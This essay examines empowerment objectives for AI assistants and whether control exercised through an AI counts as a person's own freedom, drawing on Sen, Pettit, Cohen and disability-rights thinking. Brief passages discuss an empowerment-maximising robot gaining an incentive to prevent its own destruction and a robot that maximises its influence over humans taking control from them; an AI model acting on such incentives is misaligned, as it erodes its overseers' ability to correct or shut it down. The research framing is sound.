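# Counting AI-mediated control as human empowerment

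## What an empowerment objective measures and how the assistant enters it

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can determine what happens. It began in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for simulated organisms and robots, which would seek out situations where they had more control. Several researchers have since proposed a machine that raises the empowerment of the people it works with instead of its own. Such an assistant would try to leave its user able to bring about many different things and let the user choose among them, so it would not need to know what the user wants.

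A person can bring about some outcomes alone, and others only because an AI carries out their requests. If the measure counts both, an AI can raise its score by making people more capable, or by becoming more capable itself and remaining available to carry out their requests. Which of these an empowerment objective rewards depends on mathematical details that are easy to overlook.

### Helping without guessing the goal

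Most assistive machines watch what a person does, infer what the person wants and help with that. In the formal version, called the assistance game, the human and the machine maximise a shared reward function whose content only the human knows. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) avoid assuming that a machine knows or can learn a person's actual goals, because human goals change, behaviour is not enough to identify them, and any prediction of them remains uncertain.

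*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) showed how a helper can fail when it guesses a person's goal wrongly. In the simulation, a person stands in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and a helper that can move blocks does not know which square the person is trying to reach. When the helper chose between two candidate goals and one of them was right, the person always reached it, in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was not among the candidates, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. Typically, the helper put a block on the goal and the person stopped next to it. Standing still gave the helper no new evidence about the goal, so nothing moved again.

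A helper that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, taking 4.8 steps. So guessing the person's goal is faster when the list of possible goals is short and correct, but otherwise maximising empowerment is safer.

Exact empowerment requires a lot of computation outside small grids. Du and colleagues therefore used a proxy in a study where real users steered a simulated lunar lander. They simulated many short futures from the present state and took the variance of the end states. Users landed successfully more often with help based on this proxy. The proxy is coarse because noise, as well as control, can spread the end states apart, and the method assumes that noise is uniform and weak.

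Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes a much larger claim for the same idea. It starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. If that is true, an AI that gives people more of these serves their goals, whatever they are. Cannell concludes that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us", without a detailed model of human values. One commenter objected that such an AI would have him accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell conceded that a long horizon favours saving over spending, and suggested using learned human values for the short term.

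### Empowerment as channel capacity

The original definition comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, who borrowed it from the theory of communication. There, a channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the largest amount of information that the received signal can contain about the sent one. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the sent signal and what happens afterwards as the received one:

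$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'), \qquad I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A)$$

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and *S′* is the situation a fixed number of steps later. *H(S′)* is the uncertainty about the later situation before anyone knows what the agent did, and *H(S′|A)* is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is the mutual information *I*, the part of the uncertainty about the outcome that the agent's choice accounts for. The maximum is over every probability distribution *p(a)* the agent could use to choose its actions.

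If an agent has eight buttons and each reliably produces a different outcome, its empowerment is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no choices single out one outcome in eight. With sixteen buttons, two for each of the same eight outcomes, empowerment is still 3 bits, because the duplicates add no control. If every button produces one of the eight outcomes at random, empowerment is zero, however many buttons there are. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, describe empowerment as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world.

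"Perceptibly" matters because in the 2005 definition *S′* is what the agent's own sensors read. A surgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the result, Klyubin and colleagues do not count it as the patient's control. Later authors mostly replaced sensor readings with states of the world. One reason, given by Cannell, is that an agent that maximises control over its own inputs can score highly by standing at a mirror or typing a command that echoes its words back. This change affects whether an assistant's work counts towards a person's empowerment. If an AI files someone's tax return on request and they never learn whether it went through, the filing adds nothing to their empowerment on the sensor definition, but on the state definition it adds as much as if they had watched.

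Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with an agent that likes to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but doesn't jump. By the same reasoning, an assistant adds to a person's empowerment by being available, even if nobody ever gives it an order.

The formula contains no separate term for a helper. Everything between the action and the later state, including the person's body, the furniture and the weather, belongs to the channel. When Salge and Polani compute a human's empowerment with a robot present, the robot is part of the human's surroundings, and its reactions help determine which outcome follows each action. A responsive robot increases the channel's capacity just as a longer arm would.

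### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham find channel capacity unsatisfactory as a measure of human power. It makes no reference to goals, and it assumes a person who never errs. They start instead from a set of possible goals, where a goal is any condition that the world might satisfy, and ask how well the person would do at each if they happened to want it. For a goal *g* and a present state *s*, their first equation defines a capability *C* between 0 and 1:

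$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s\\ 0 & \text{if the world has ended without } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The third line sends the calculation one step into the future. The expected value 𝔼 averages over the possible next states *s′*, and the discount factor *γ*, a little below 1, makes each step of delay cost something. Followed through to the end, *C* is the probability that the person attains the goal, marked down for the time it takes. The second equation combines all the goals into one number of bits:

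$$\text{Power}(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent *ζ* rewards reliability. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue for 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has two goals at capability 1, which sum to 2 and give 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between two outcomes, has four goals at capability ½. Without the exponent these would also sum to 2, but squaring turns each ½ into ¼, so the sum is 1 and the person has 0 bits. This seems right, since the second person can choose only which coin to toss.

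When someone can attain any one of *k* goals for sure, and delay is negligible, the power is log₂ *k*, the same as the channel capacity. The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain or people make mistakes. Unlike channel capacity, the power measure uses goals that can each cover many states, so "the roof no longer leaks" counts as attained whichever roofer did the work. But the result then depends on which goals the designer lists, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that listing many fine variations of one goal and a single coarse version of another will distort the number.

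The expected value in the first equation depends on how everyone behaves. Heitzig and Potham specify this with an axiom: the capability depends only on the probabilities of possible futures, given that the person acts to attain *g*, other people act on an average of their own possible goals, and the robot follows its own policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot's behaviour is therefore part of the probability calculation for every goal on the list. If the robot will fetch a tool when someone asks, every goal that needs the tool has a higher *C*, so the person has more power, and no later step subtracts the robot's contribution.

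The earlier version of the measure, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), makes the same choice. It calculates two success probabilities for each goal. The first guides the simulated person's decisions and is calculated as if the robot will do the worst thing its commitments allow. The second goes into the power score and is based on what the robot will actually do. The score therefore includes help that the robot gives without having promised it.

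The robot can help with any of the person's possible goals without knowing which one they have, because the person can tell it what to do. The person's goal determines the order they give, the order changes the state the robot perceives, and the robot's policy turns that state into the outcome. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes a simple version, in which a robot has a fixed number of buttons, labels each with one of its own policies, and commits to following the policy on whichever button the person presses. To maximise the person's power, it looks for the set of policies that together serve the widest range of goals. A more capable robot has better policies to put on the buttons, which raises the person's score.

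### Eight outcomes alone, sixty-four by command

Suppose a woman can settle three independent yes-or-no matters at home by herself: whether the heating is on, whether the front door is locked, and whether the dog gets a walk. She can bring about any of eight combinations, so she has 3 bits of empowerment. She then acquires an assistant that will, on request, repair the roof, file her taxes and move her savings to another bank. With the assistant, she can bring about any of the sixty-four combinations of all six matters, so she has 6 bits.

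Channel capacity and the goal-based measure agree on both figures, as long as the assistant is reliable and quick. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires that power over independent parts of the world adds up, so three further yes-or-no matters add 3 bits, whether the person or the assistant does the work.

An assistant can also increase her power without making any new outcome possible. Suppose she could attempt eight things alone but succeeded at each only half the time. With *ζ* at 2, her power would be log₂(8 × ¼), or 1 bit. An assistant that made her certain to succeed at the same eight things would raise it to 3 bits. Helping her succeed sooner would also raise her power, through the discount factor.

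The figure of 6 bits holds only if she can find and give the right order. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses correctly less often as the menu grows. By their formula, someone who picks the intended item 74% of the time from a menu of eight picks it only 24% of the time from a menu of sixty-four. That person has about 2.1 bits with the short menu and 1.9 with the long one, so the extra items leave them slightly worse off. A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding items, because that measure is calculated as if the person always chose correctly.

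### Influence over the robot as something to preserve

In the example, the woman's orders are useful because the assistant responds to them. Salge and Polani measure this responsiveness with human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. It is one of three channel capacities they proposed for a robot to maintain as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules by which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. They wanted a substitute because present robots cannot interpret words like "harm". Transfer empowerment stands in for obedience, the robot's control over its own surroundings for self-protection, and the human's control over theirs for the human's safety.

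A robot that maximises transfer empowerment has an incentive to stay where the human can affect it, which Salge and Polani call "operational proximity". In one simulation, the robot shuts down if a person comes too close. Transfer empowerment is highest in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person's step forward or back determines whether the robot runs. In another, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, so transfer empowerment is high wherever the line of sight is clear, even far from the person.

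The measure rewards a robot for reacting consistently, whatever the reaction is. A robot that always went left when the person waved right would score as well as one that went right, because the person could learn the pattern and use it to steer the robot. Salge and Polani suggest that people could develop a language of gestures this way over time, and that the robot's actions would amplify their own.

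They also observe that control over a shared variable is a limited resource. In the ring around the person, the human's power over the robot's position rises exactly where the robot's own power over it falls. They therefore prefer to maximise the human's influence over the robot, since maximising the robot's influence over the human would give the robot an incentive to take control away.

Salge and Polani distinguish two routes by which the human's action can affect the robot's later sensor reading. The human can change the world directly, as when someone pushes a door and the robot sees it open. Or the human can do something that the robot perceives and responds to by changing the world. AI-mediated control takes the second route. Channel capacity measures the combined influence of both routes without distinguishing them.

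A robot can also extend a person's reach without receiving orders. In a further simulation, a laser beam blocks the human's way but does not harm the robot. A robot that maximises human empowerment moves into the beam, which lets the person walk through. The human does the walking, but the passage is open only while the robot stands there. Du and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a robot that clears a blocked hallway and one that carries the person down it. They favour clearing because it leaves the human as the main actor. But if the carrier goes wherever its passenger points, pointing determines the destination as well as walking would, so both robots score the same under the formula. The set-up of their block-moving simulation, not the formula, favours clearing, because the helper there can only move blocks and takes no orders.

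These are all small simulated worlds. Salge and Polani present them as proofs of principle and compute empowerment over only a few steps. Over such a short horizon, a robot that blocks a laser does as much for the empowerment of the person it protects as a robot that switches the laser off for good.

### Whose are the extra three bits?

There is a fairly strong mathematical reason to credit the 6 bits to the woman. An outcome cannot contain more information about her choice than her order did. If her assistant could produce a million different results but accepted only "yes" or "no", it would add at most 1 bit to her empowerment. The channel capacity also excludes whatever the assistant decides at its own discretion. If she asks for a repaired roof and the assistant picks one of thirty roofers by a rule she has no influence over, the choice of roofer adds nothing to her score. The 6 bits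 therefore measure only her own selection among sixty-four outcomes.

The calculation assumes that the assistant will keep responding as it does. The woman can use the extra bits it gives her, but someone else can withdraw them. If the assistant's developer changed its policy overnight so that it no longer touched bank accounts, she would have 5 bits, even though her skills, house and wishes were the same. Without the assistant, she would have 3.

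Heitzig and Potham are aware of the gap. In one of their examples, a person has power *y* while the robot is active and a smaller power *x* while it is not, and this difference gives the robot a reason to prevent its own destruction. But the objective includes only the power the person has in each situation that arises, which is *y* while the robot is running. Looking further ahead does not change this by itself, because the long-term score adds up the same quantity over future states, and the assistant is still active in all of them unless the designer has written its failure or removal into the model of the world.

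So the woman would score 6 bits whether the assistant did the three chores for her or had taught her to do them. When asked whether an empowering AI would try to change people's minds to make them more capable, Cannell expected that it would eventually, but thought it "likely easier for the AGI itself to do the hard work". He meant this as reassurance, but it is also a fair prediction that the objective selects for an assistant that does the work itself when that is easier than teaching it.

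Separating the cases requires both her total power, which is what she can bring about with the AI available, and her independent power, which is what she could bring about without it. The difference between them, 3 bits here, is the uplift. Neither channel capacity nor the goal-based measure gives this difference, because each is calculated only for the world with the assistant in it.

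## The case for counting control through others as one's own

The woman in the example has three extra bits because an assistant will repair her roof, file her taxes and move her savings when she tells it to. Philosophers have argued for decades about similar cases in which the helpers are doctors, police officers and public health services. The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known defence of counting such help as part of a person's own freedom, and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known objection.

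### Who operates the controls

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguishes negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people or the state, from positive freedom, what a person can actually do or be. A man who goes hungry because wages are low, although nobody has stopped him from looking for better-paid work, keeps all his negative freedom but lacks the positive freedom to eat properly. The economist Frank Knight preferred to say that such a man lacks power. Sen thinks the word matters little, provided the lack gets the weight it deserves. Positive freedom, under either name, is close to what an empowerment measure is meant to count.

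Other people can add to a person's freedom. Sri Lanka began distributing free or subsidised food in 1942 and greatly expanded its medical system in the same decade. Its death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. Sen counts this as an expansion of people's freedom to live long, although most of those who lived longer did not run the food or medical programmes themselves.

Sen drew the distinction between direct control and effective freedom most sharply in his book *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). People have direct control over an outcome when they operate the controls themselves. They have effective freedom when someone else operates the controls as they would choose, and does so because they would choose it. Sen's reasons are partly practical. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon 2015) quotes his remark that it is often very hard, if not impossible, to give each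 person all the levers of control over their own life.

*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) discusses two of Sen's earlier examples. In one, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because the patient preferred to avoid it, although they think this lowers the chance of recovery. In the other, police officers prevent street crime, which serves the liberty of a man who does not want to be mugged, even though the police exercise the control.

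Not everyone accepted that these are cases of liberty. The cases came from Sen's work on social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Sen described liberty there by comparing what happens with what a person would have chosen, whoever does the choosing. Several critics thought this description was misleading. One of them, Sugden (1985), argued in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* that Sen's 1983 defence of it failed.

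### Preferences that decide the outcome

Pettit restates the dispute as one between two definitions of being decisive. On the narrow definition, which he calls decisive choice, people are decisive between A and B only if they can choose between them. On the broad one, which he calls decisive preference, they are also decisive if what they would have chosen, given the choice, determines whether A or B comes about. Pettit agrees with Sen that decisive preference is enough for freedom.

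A person controls an outcome only if it comes about because they prefer it. Regularly getting what they want isn't enough. Suppose a canteen serves fish every day to a man who wants fish nine days in ten. He usually gets what he wants, but his preference has no effect, because he gets fish on the tenth day too. His empowerment over lunch, measured as channel capacity, is zero bits, which is consistent with Pettit's view.

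Pettit also requires that a preference be decisive whatever its content, so the person must get A if they prefer A and B if they prefer B. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by coming to prefer his cell. Standard consumer theory has no such requirement. It values a set of options by the best item in it, so removing all the others leaves the consumer no worse off. Sen rejects this, and an empowerment measure departs from it too, because someone with only one possible outcome has zero bits of empowerment however much they like that outcome. Pettit adds his own requirement that the preference should not depend on help that the helper can withdraw at will.

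Pettit assumes that what a person "would have chosen" reflects how they are actually disposed to choose, because otherwise acting on it gives them no power. By this standard, an assistant does not empower its user by doing what she would want if she were wiser. Pettit also points out that someone may prefer A when nobody else is involved and B when other people want B. For example, a man who likes the window seat may prefer his sister to have it when they travel together, so an assistant that always books it for him could act against his preference.

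### Active and virtual control

Helpers can follow a person's preferences in several ways. They may act on what the person says now or on past instructions. They may guess what the person wants, knowing that they will lose the job if they guess badly. Or they may try to satisfy someone else with similar preferences, while the person accepts this only because it works.

In some of these arrangements the person does nothing for long periods. Pettit calls their control virtual, meaning that they would review the arrangement and change it if results stopped matching their preference. In active control, the preference guides what happens at the time.

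In a later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, Pettit (2009) treats the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of the one between direct and indirect control, so all four combinations are possible. A driver who swerves round a pothole has direct and active control. If she drives home by habit, paying little attention but ready to correct a wrong turn, her control is direct and virtual. A patient whose stated wish guides the doctors has indirect and active control. A householder who lets the cleaner work in his own way, and has never needed to complain, has indirect and virtual control.

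Virtual control requires that the person would find out about a problem and could then do something about it. In Pettit's main examples, which are political, governments respect citizens' preferences because they fear a hostile reaction, because activists with similar interests press them, or because the people who make the rules have to live under them. He claims only that this approximates freedom, at a very modest level and in a collective form. For someone whose AI files her tax returns, finding out about a mistake may be harder than correcting it. If nothing would ever bring a mistake to her attention, she has no virtual control over how the AI fills in the forms, even if she is ready to correct mistakes and the AI happens to make none.

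### Cohen's athleticism objection

Sen wants governments to judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning the valuable things they are free to do or be, such as eating well, staying healthy or moving about. Cohen (1993), in *Equality of What?*, agreed with him that neither the goods people own nor the pleasure they get is the right measure, but thought that capability was too narrow a replacement. As Begon and Pettit report it, the objection runs roughly as follows:

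1. Goods do things for people that matter apart from any pleasure. Food, for example, nourishes them.
2. Many of these benefits reach people who do nothing to get them. A baby does not feed itself, and neither does a patient on a drip.
3. Sen measures people's advantage by their capabilities, which are freedoms to achieve things.
4. If having such a freedom means being able to achieve the benefit oneself, the measure leaves out the baby and the patient, who are plainly better off for being fed.
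5. If it does not mean this, people count as free whenever the world happens to suit them, and freedom no longer requires control.

Cohen called the view that leaves out the baby and the patient "athletic". In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of *Inequality Reexamined*, he wrote that "there are many benefits I get which I do not literally succeed in getting". He argued that a successful exercise of freedom is valuable both because the world conforms to my will and because I bring that about, but that the second sometimes does not matter much. He also accused Sen of seeing freedom in cases where a preference merely happened to be satisfied.

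An empowerment measure has much the same problem. If it leaves out everything the AI does, it omits a roof repair that the woman asked for and got, but if it counts everything the AI does that suits her, it no longer measures how much her choices determine.

### Replies to Cohen

Sen answered that he had never intended athleticism. He wrote that active choice is an important part of living freely, but that public action and other people's choices can also expand what a person can achieve.

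Pettit replies more precisely that Cohen mistook decisive preference for decisive choice. The unconscious patient does not exert herself, but the doctors act because of her preference, so the case is neither athletic nor a matter of luck. He says the same of the police, assuming that citizens generally want safe streets, that the police act because of this wish, and that they would have to change their ways if they ignored it. If any of these assumptions is false, the man who escapes mugging has only been lucky. Pettit doesn't try to answer the charge that some of Sen's other examples are just matters of luck.

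I would give Cohen's complaint more weight than Pettit does, because Sen's formulations of freedom differ. Under his 1992 definition, a person has effective freedom only if whoever is at the controls acts *because* of what that person would choose. Elsewhere, in a passage Begon quotes, he allows that a person's freedom grows when something they value happens, even if they had nothing to do with it. Cohen's complaint is fair against this looser version but doesn't apply to the 1992 definition.

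Begon defends the capability approach differently. She accepts that freedom requires control, and also that people benefit from things they do not control. She argues that these claims are compatible because capabilities are a goal for public policy and need not be a complete account of well-being. A liberal state should respect people's ability to form their own aims, so it has reason to give them control even where someone else could secure the same benefit without consulting them. Begon does not try to persuade readers who do not value autonomy.

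Begon wants people to control which opportunities are available to them, as well as which ones they take up. This seems to imply that eradicating malaria is not enough, and that people should also have a say in whether there is malaria where they live. Many defenders of capabilities regard this consequence as absurd, but Begon accepts it. Her notion of control is less demanding than it sounds, because she follows Pettit in holding that a decisive preference is sufficient for control. The patient whose doctors act on her wishes is therefore free on Begon's account too.

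So neither side in this dispute has a good reason to refuse to count the woman's three extra bits as hers merely because an assistant does the work. The two sides disagree about help that does not respond to what she wants. Begon's distinction between what is good for people and what an institution should pursue also applies here. A designer can agree that control through an AI is the user's own and valuable to her, and still score the AI on something narrower.

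### Independence as deciding how help is given

Begon also discusses a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she likes because servants have to obey her. To avoid ethical worries about employing servants, Begon suggests replacing them with machines that do the same work.

Disabled people had already put this idea into political practice. The independent living movement developed around 1970 among disabled students in Berkeley, California, who wanted to live outside hospitals and family homes. Adolf Ratzka, who brought its ideas to Sweden and relied on personal assistants himself, explained that independent living means having the same choice and control in everyday life that non-disabled people take for granted. It does not mean wanting to do everything by oneself or needing nobody. He wanted the person who uses the assistance to decide who works, on which tasks, when, and how.

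Suppose one man takes two hours to dress himself and is then too tired to go out, while another dresses in fifteen minutes with help and leaves for work. The independent living movement considers the second man more independent, even though the first does more unaided, and I think it is right about what most people would want for themselves. It would also be arbitrary to call someone dependent because an assistant buttons her shirt, when no one says that of an executive who relies on a secretary, a driver and the people who grow his food.

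This is a serious objection to any objective that rewards an AI only for what people can do without it, since such an AI would have little reason to help someone who will never be able to do a task alone. But the movement's definition excludes a lot of help. If an agency sends whoever is on shift and puts its clients to bed at eight because that suits the rota, it provides care without giving them control. To have control, the person has to be able to instruct the helper and to replace one who does not listen.

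### When a tool becomes part of a person's capacities

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that some things outside the body are literally part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

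For Clark and Chalmers, Otto's notebook counts as holding his beliefs because it is constantly in his life, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. Not every reference book meets these conditions. They also mention that Otto consciously endorsed each entry in the past, though they are less sure that this is necessary. They see no reason in principle why another person could not play the same part. A waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about which meals she likes, and an accountant or a secretary might hold others.

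On this view, taking away Otto's notebook is a poor way to measure what he can do by himself, just as blindfolding a sighted person is a poor way to measure her abilities. An AI assistant that stores its user's appointments, addresses and tastes might likewise count as part of her own abilities. But it is a less stable store than the notebook, which contains only what Otto put there. An assistant can revise its own records, and its developer can change how it reads them, so a user who accepts its answers automatically may be accepting entries she never made or endorsed. The argument also covers only what people know and remember, so it doesn't extend to an assistant that acts for its user, for example by repairing her roof.

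### The views applied to four cases

The simplest case is a passenger who tells an obedient driver where to go. She lacks direct control because she does not operate the car, but her choice is decisive by Pettit's definition because it settles where the car goes. This meets a stricter standard than Sen or Pettit requires. If she does not care which route the driver takes, her control over the route is virtual, provided she would notice a bad one and say so. Under Pettit's requirement about content, if the driver will take her to the station but not to a rival firm's office, she is not free in respect of that choice, even if she only ever wants to go to the station.

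A hired personal assistant does many things without being told each time. After a year he knows how his employer takes her tea and which callers she wants to avoid. She controls how her tea is made through her past instructions and her ability to correct him, and if those are why he makes it as she likes, her preference determines the result. The channel-capacity formula also counts this as her control, as long as some action of hers would change what he does.

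A public campaign that eradicates malaria is a harder case. Sen says the residents' freedom has grown, because they get something nearly all of them would have chosen. Cohen says they have gained a benefit without exercising control. Pettit's answer depends on why the campaign happened and whether it would have changed course if residents had objected. Even if it would have, no resident could have changed its course alone, so any control belongs to the residents collectively.

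The two measures of power also differ here. If a villager has a 20% chance of catching malaria this year and can do nothing about it, her channel capacity with respect to malaria is zero both before and after eradication, although good health will let her do more of everything else. On Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure, her capability before eradication is 0.8 for the goal of staying well and 0.2 for the goal of catching malaria. Ignoring delay, the squares of these add up to 0.68, which gives −0.56 bits. After eradication, the capabilities are 1 and 0, which gives 0 bits. Her score rises even though her choices make no difference to the outcome in either case. This happens because the exponent that marks down unreliable outcomes raises the score when an outcome becomes certain, even if the person has no influence over it. So this measure gives some credit for the kind of good fortune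 that Cohen refused to call freedom.

The last case is an AI that acts on an inferred wish. Suppose the woman's assistant notices a better interest rate, concludes that she would want it, and moves her savings without asking. If the assistant would have left the money alone had she preferred her old bank, then her preference decided the outcome. A correct guess alone is not enough. People could rely on the block-moving helper of Du and colleagues only if they wanted one of the two goals on its list, so how much power their preference had depended on what they wanted.

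She may also have had no preference until somebody raised the question. *Neglected topos in behavioural normative economics*, a paper on freedom in the economics of choice, holds that people control the process of choosing only if they can assess the options and form preferences reflectively, so that they can identify with their choices and take responsibility for them. An assistant that acts before she has thought about the matter skips this reflection. Sen's lecture gives a related reason for caution. He argues that doing something is not the same as choosing to do it. A man fasts only if he could have eaten. If his assistant inferred that he wanted to fast and emptied the refrigerator, he would go without food as he had planned, but he would no longer be fasting.

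Channel capacity can also give a different result from Pettit's test when the assistant infers a person's wishes. Channel capacity measures how much outcomes depend on what she does from now on, whereas Pettit's test is whether they depend on what she prefers. If the assistant inferred her wishes from last year's records and will move the money whatever she does today, the transfer adds nothing to her empowerment, even if those records reflect her preferences perfectly. If it instead infers them from her present behaviour, the transfer can count, because she could in principle behave differently, although she may not know which behaviour would stop it.

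Asking her first removes most of these difficulties, but answering yes or no to one proposed transfer gives her at most one bit of control.

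## Control that depends on another's goodwill

A woman whose AI assistant asks before moving her savings decides whether they move, but not whether the assistant will still follow her instructions next month. Pettit thinks this makes her less free today, even if the assistant never stops following them, but Sen only partly agrees.

### Three ways of leaving the house

Begon's disabled woman with obedient servants comes from an example of Sen's. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines a woman who cannot leave her house without help, and compares three situations:

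- Nobody helps her, so she stays in.
- Helpers always come when she wants them, because the local social security system provides them or because volunteers are kind. She goes out whenever she likes.
- She has well-paid servants who have to obey her. She goes out whenever she likes.

On the capability approach, her freedom depends on whether she can actually do what she would choose to do. She can go out with the help of either volunteers or servants, so the two situations are the same in this respect, and both are very different from being stuck indoors. (Sen sets aside the servants' own freedom.) The empowerment formulas also give the two situations the same score, as long as the volunteers turn up as reliably as the servants do.

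On Pettit's view, only the woman with servants is free to go out.

### Freedom as having no master

Pettit calls his view republican, after a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. In this view, people are free if nobody dominates them. To dominate someone is to have the power to interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to respect the interests they themselves would acknowledge. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases is still unfree, because the master has this power even if he never uses it.

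In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash retells Pettit's main illustration, from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband lets her do almost anything she wants within the conventions of the time. He forbids her macaroons, but she can hide them in her skirts. Pettit says that she has free rein but isn't free, because her husband can pull in the reins whenever he likes.

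Pettit gives another example, closer to the situation of a technology company, in which an oil-rich ruler decides on a whim to spend his income on his poor subjects. He pays for food, foreign teachers and cheap public helicopters, and he flies the seriously ill abroad for treatment. His subjects may decline any of it. Pettit grants that they are much better off and that the gifts will probably continue. He still denies that they have the capability to be well fed or healthy, because nothing obliges the ruler to keep giving.

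Pettit argues that if favour were enough for freedom, people whose superiors thwart them could free themselves by learning to flatter those superiors or hide from them. The ruler's subjects could make their benefits more secure by fawning on his family. Pettit finds it absurd to call this an increase in freedom. He is convincing about how dependence affects people's behaviour, but his argument is weaker as a proof that they are unfree, since a successful flatterer does gain options she lacked before. We can admit this while deploring how she got them.

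Pettit also allows that independence from others' favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for them to impose their will. These degrees matter in practice because hardly anyone is completely protected from other people's power.

### Sen's answer

Sen concedes that the woman with servants is free in a way that the woman with volunteers is not, and that the capability approach misses the difference. But he rejects the idea that republican freedom could replace capability. If republican freedom were the only kind, the woman with no help and the woman with volunteers would be equally unfree, and a town that organised help for disabled people would not have made anyone freer.

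Sen makes the same point about schools. Most parents cannot start one and depend on public policy, but when a school opens nearby, their children are freer to get an education. When the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that people could follow any religion they liked, he gave real freedom to most of his subjects, although they could not have stopped him from deciding otherwise. Sen therefore wants to keep several ideas of freedom together: what people can do, whether they depend on anyone's will, and whether anyone actually interferes with them.

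He is right that one verdict of "free" or "unfree" leaves out too much. But he makes the republican view look worse than it is by treating help from the social security system and help from volunteers as the same case. In the 2001 version of the example, which Qizilbash quotes, the only helpers are volunteers. Volunteers can stop coming whenever they like, but an agency with a legal duty to help can't stop unless the law changes. Pettit objects mainly to favours that the giver can withdraw at will, and in his later work he wants the state to guarantee people social, medical and judicial security. So a republican can agree that the town's service adds to the woman's freedom if she can claim the help as a right.

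Christian List, in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004), argues that republican freedom is formally very similar to the liberty in Sen's work on social choice, and so inherits a paradox that Sen published in 1970. Sen illustrates the paradox with two people and an allegedly pornographic book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude read it. If each decides only about his own reading, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude did. An assistant that obeyed two householders, each on his own affairs, could likewise produce a result that both like less than an available alternative.

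### Dependence and disability

Qizilbash tries to distinguish the volunteers from the servants within the capability approach. People value self-respect as well as being able to go out, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes the social bases of self-respect in her list of central human capabilities. If the woman can respect herself when she employs servants but not when she relies on volunteers, then she has more capabilities with the servants.

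Qizilbash's proposal distinguishes the two situations only if dependence hurts her self-respect. If she is happy to rely on volunteers, the situations count as equal again, because the proposal doesn't account for the risk that the volunteers will stop coming.

Pettit and Nussbaum disagree about how much dependence a just society should try to remove. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit warned that a disabled person who desperately needs a particular helper will put up with petty interference and do whatever it takes to placate the helper. He wanted to reduce this vulnerability by promoting people's economic and social independence. Nussbaum regards unequal dependence as a normal part of life, because everyone begins in it and some people never leave it. She therefore also asks whether carers have decent lives. But she is suspicious of talk about the need for care, because it sometimes hides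 the fact that a person could manage alone in a better-designed building.

De Wispelaere and Casassas, in *A Life of One's Own*, probably offer the most practical way to combine the two views. They agree with Sen that disabled people need enough support to live well, and with Pettit that the support should not leave them at anyone's mercy. A service that a social worker can refuse at discretion fails the second condition even if the social worker never refuses it. De Wispelaere and Casassas therefore favour direct payments, which disabled people can use to hire their own helpers. They also propose a legal right to challenge every stage of a decision about support, from the assessment of needs to the quality and timing of the help.

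Under these arrangements, the woman needs as much help as before but has less reason to please any particular helper. De Wispelaere and Casassas do not claim that direct payments solve everything, and they quote two other scholars' warning that legal complaints require knowledge, confidence and persistence. People who rely heavily on others may be short of all three.

### What proxy control costs

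People often give up control willingly. The psychologist Albert Bandura called the result proxy control, in which people have some influence over those with power instead of acting themselves. He later spoke of proxy agency, which he distinguished from acting alone and from acting jointly with others.

Bandura (1982), in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, explains why handing over control is attractive. Skills take long hours to learn and more work to maintain as methods change. Whoever is in control is also responsible when things go wrong. Laboratory studies tend to miss this because they typically let people control something unpleasant with a simple response that takes no skill and carries no risk. Nearly everybody prefers control under those conditions.

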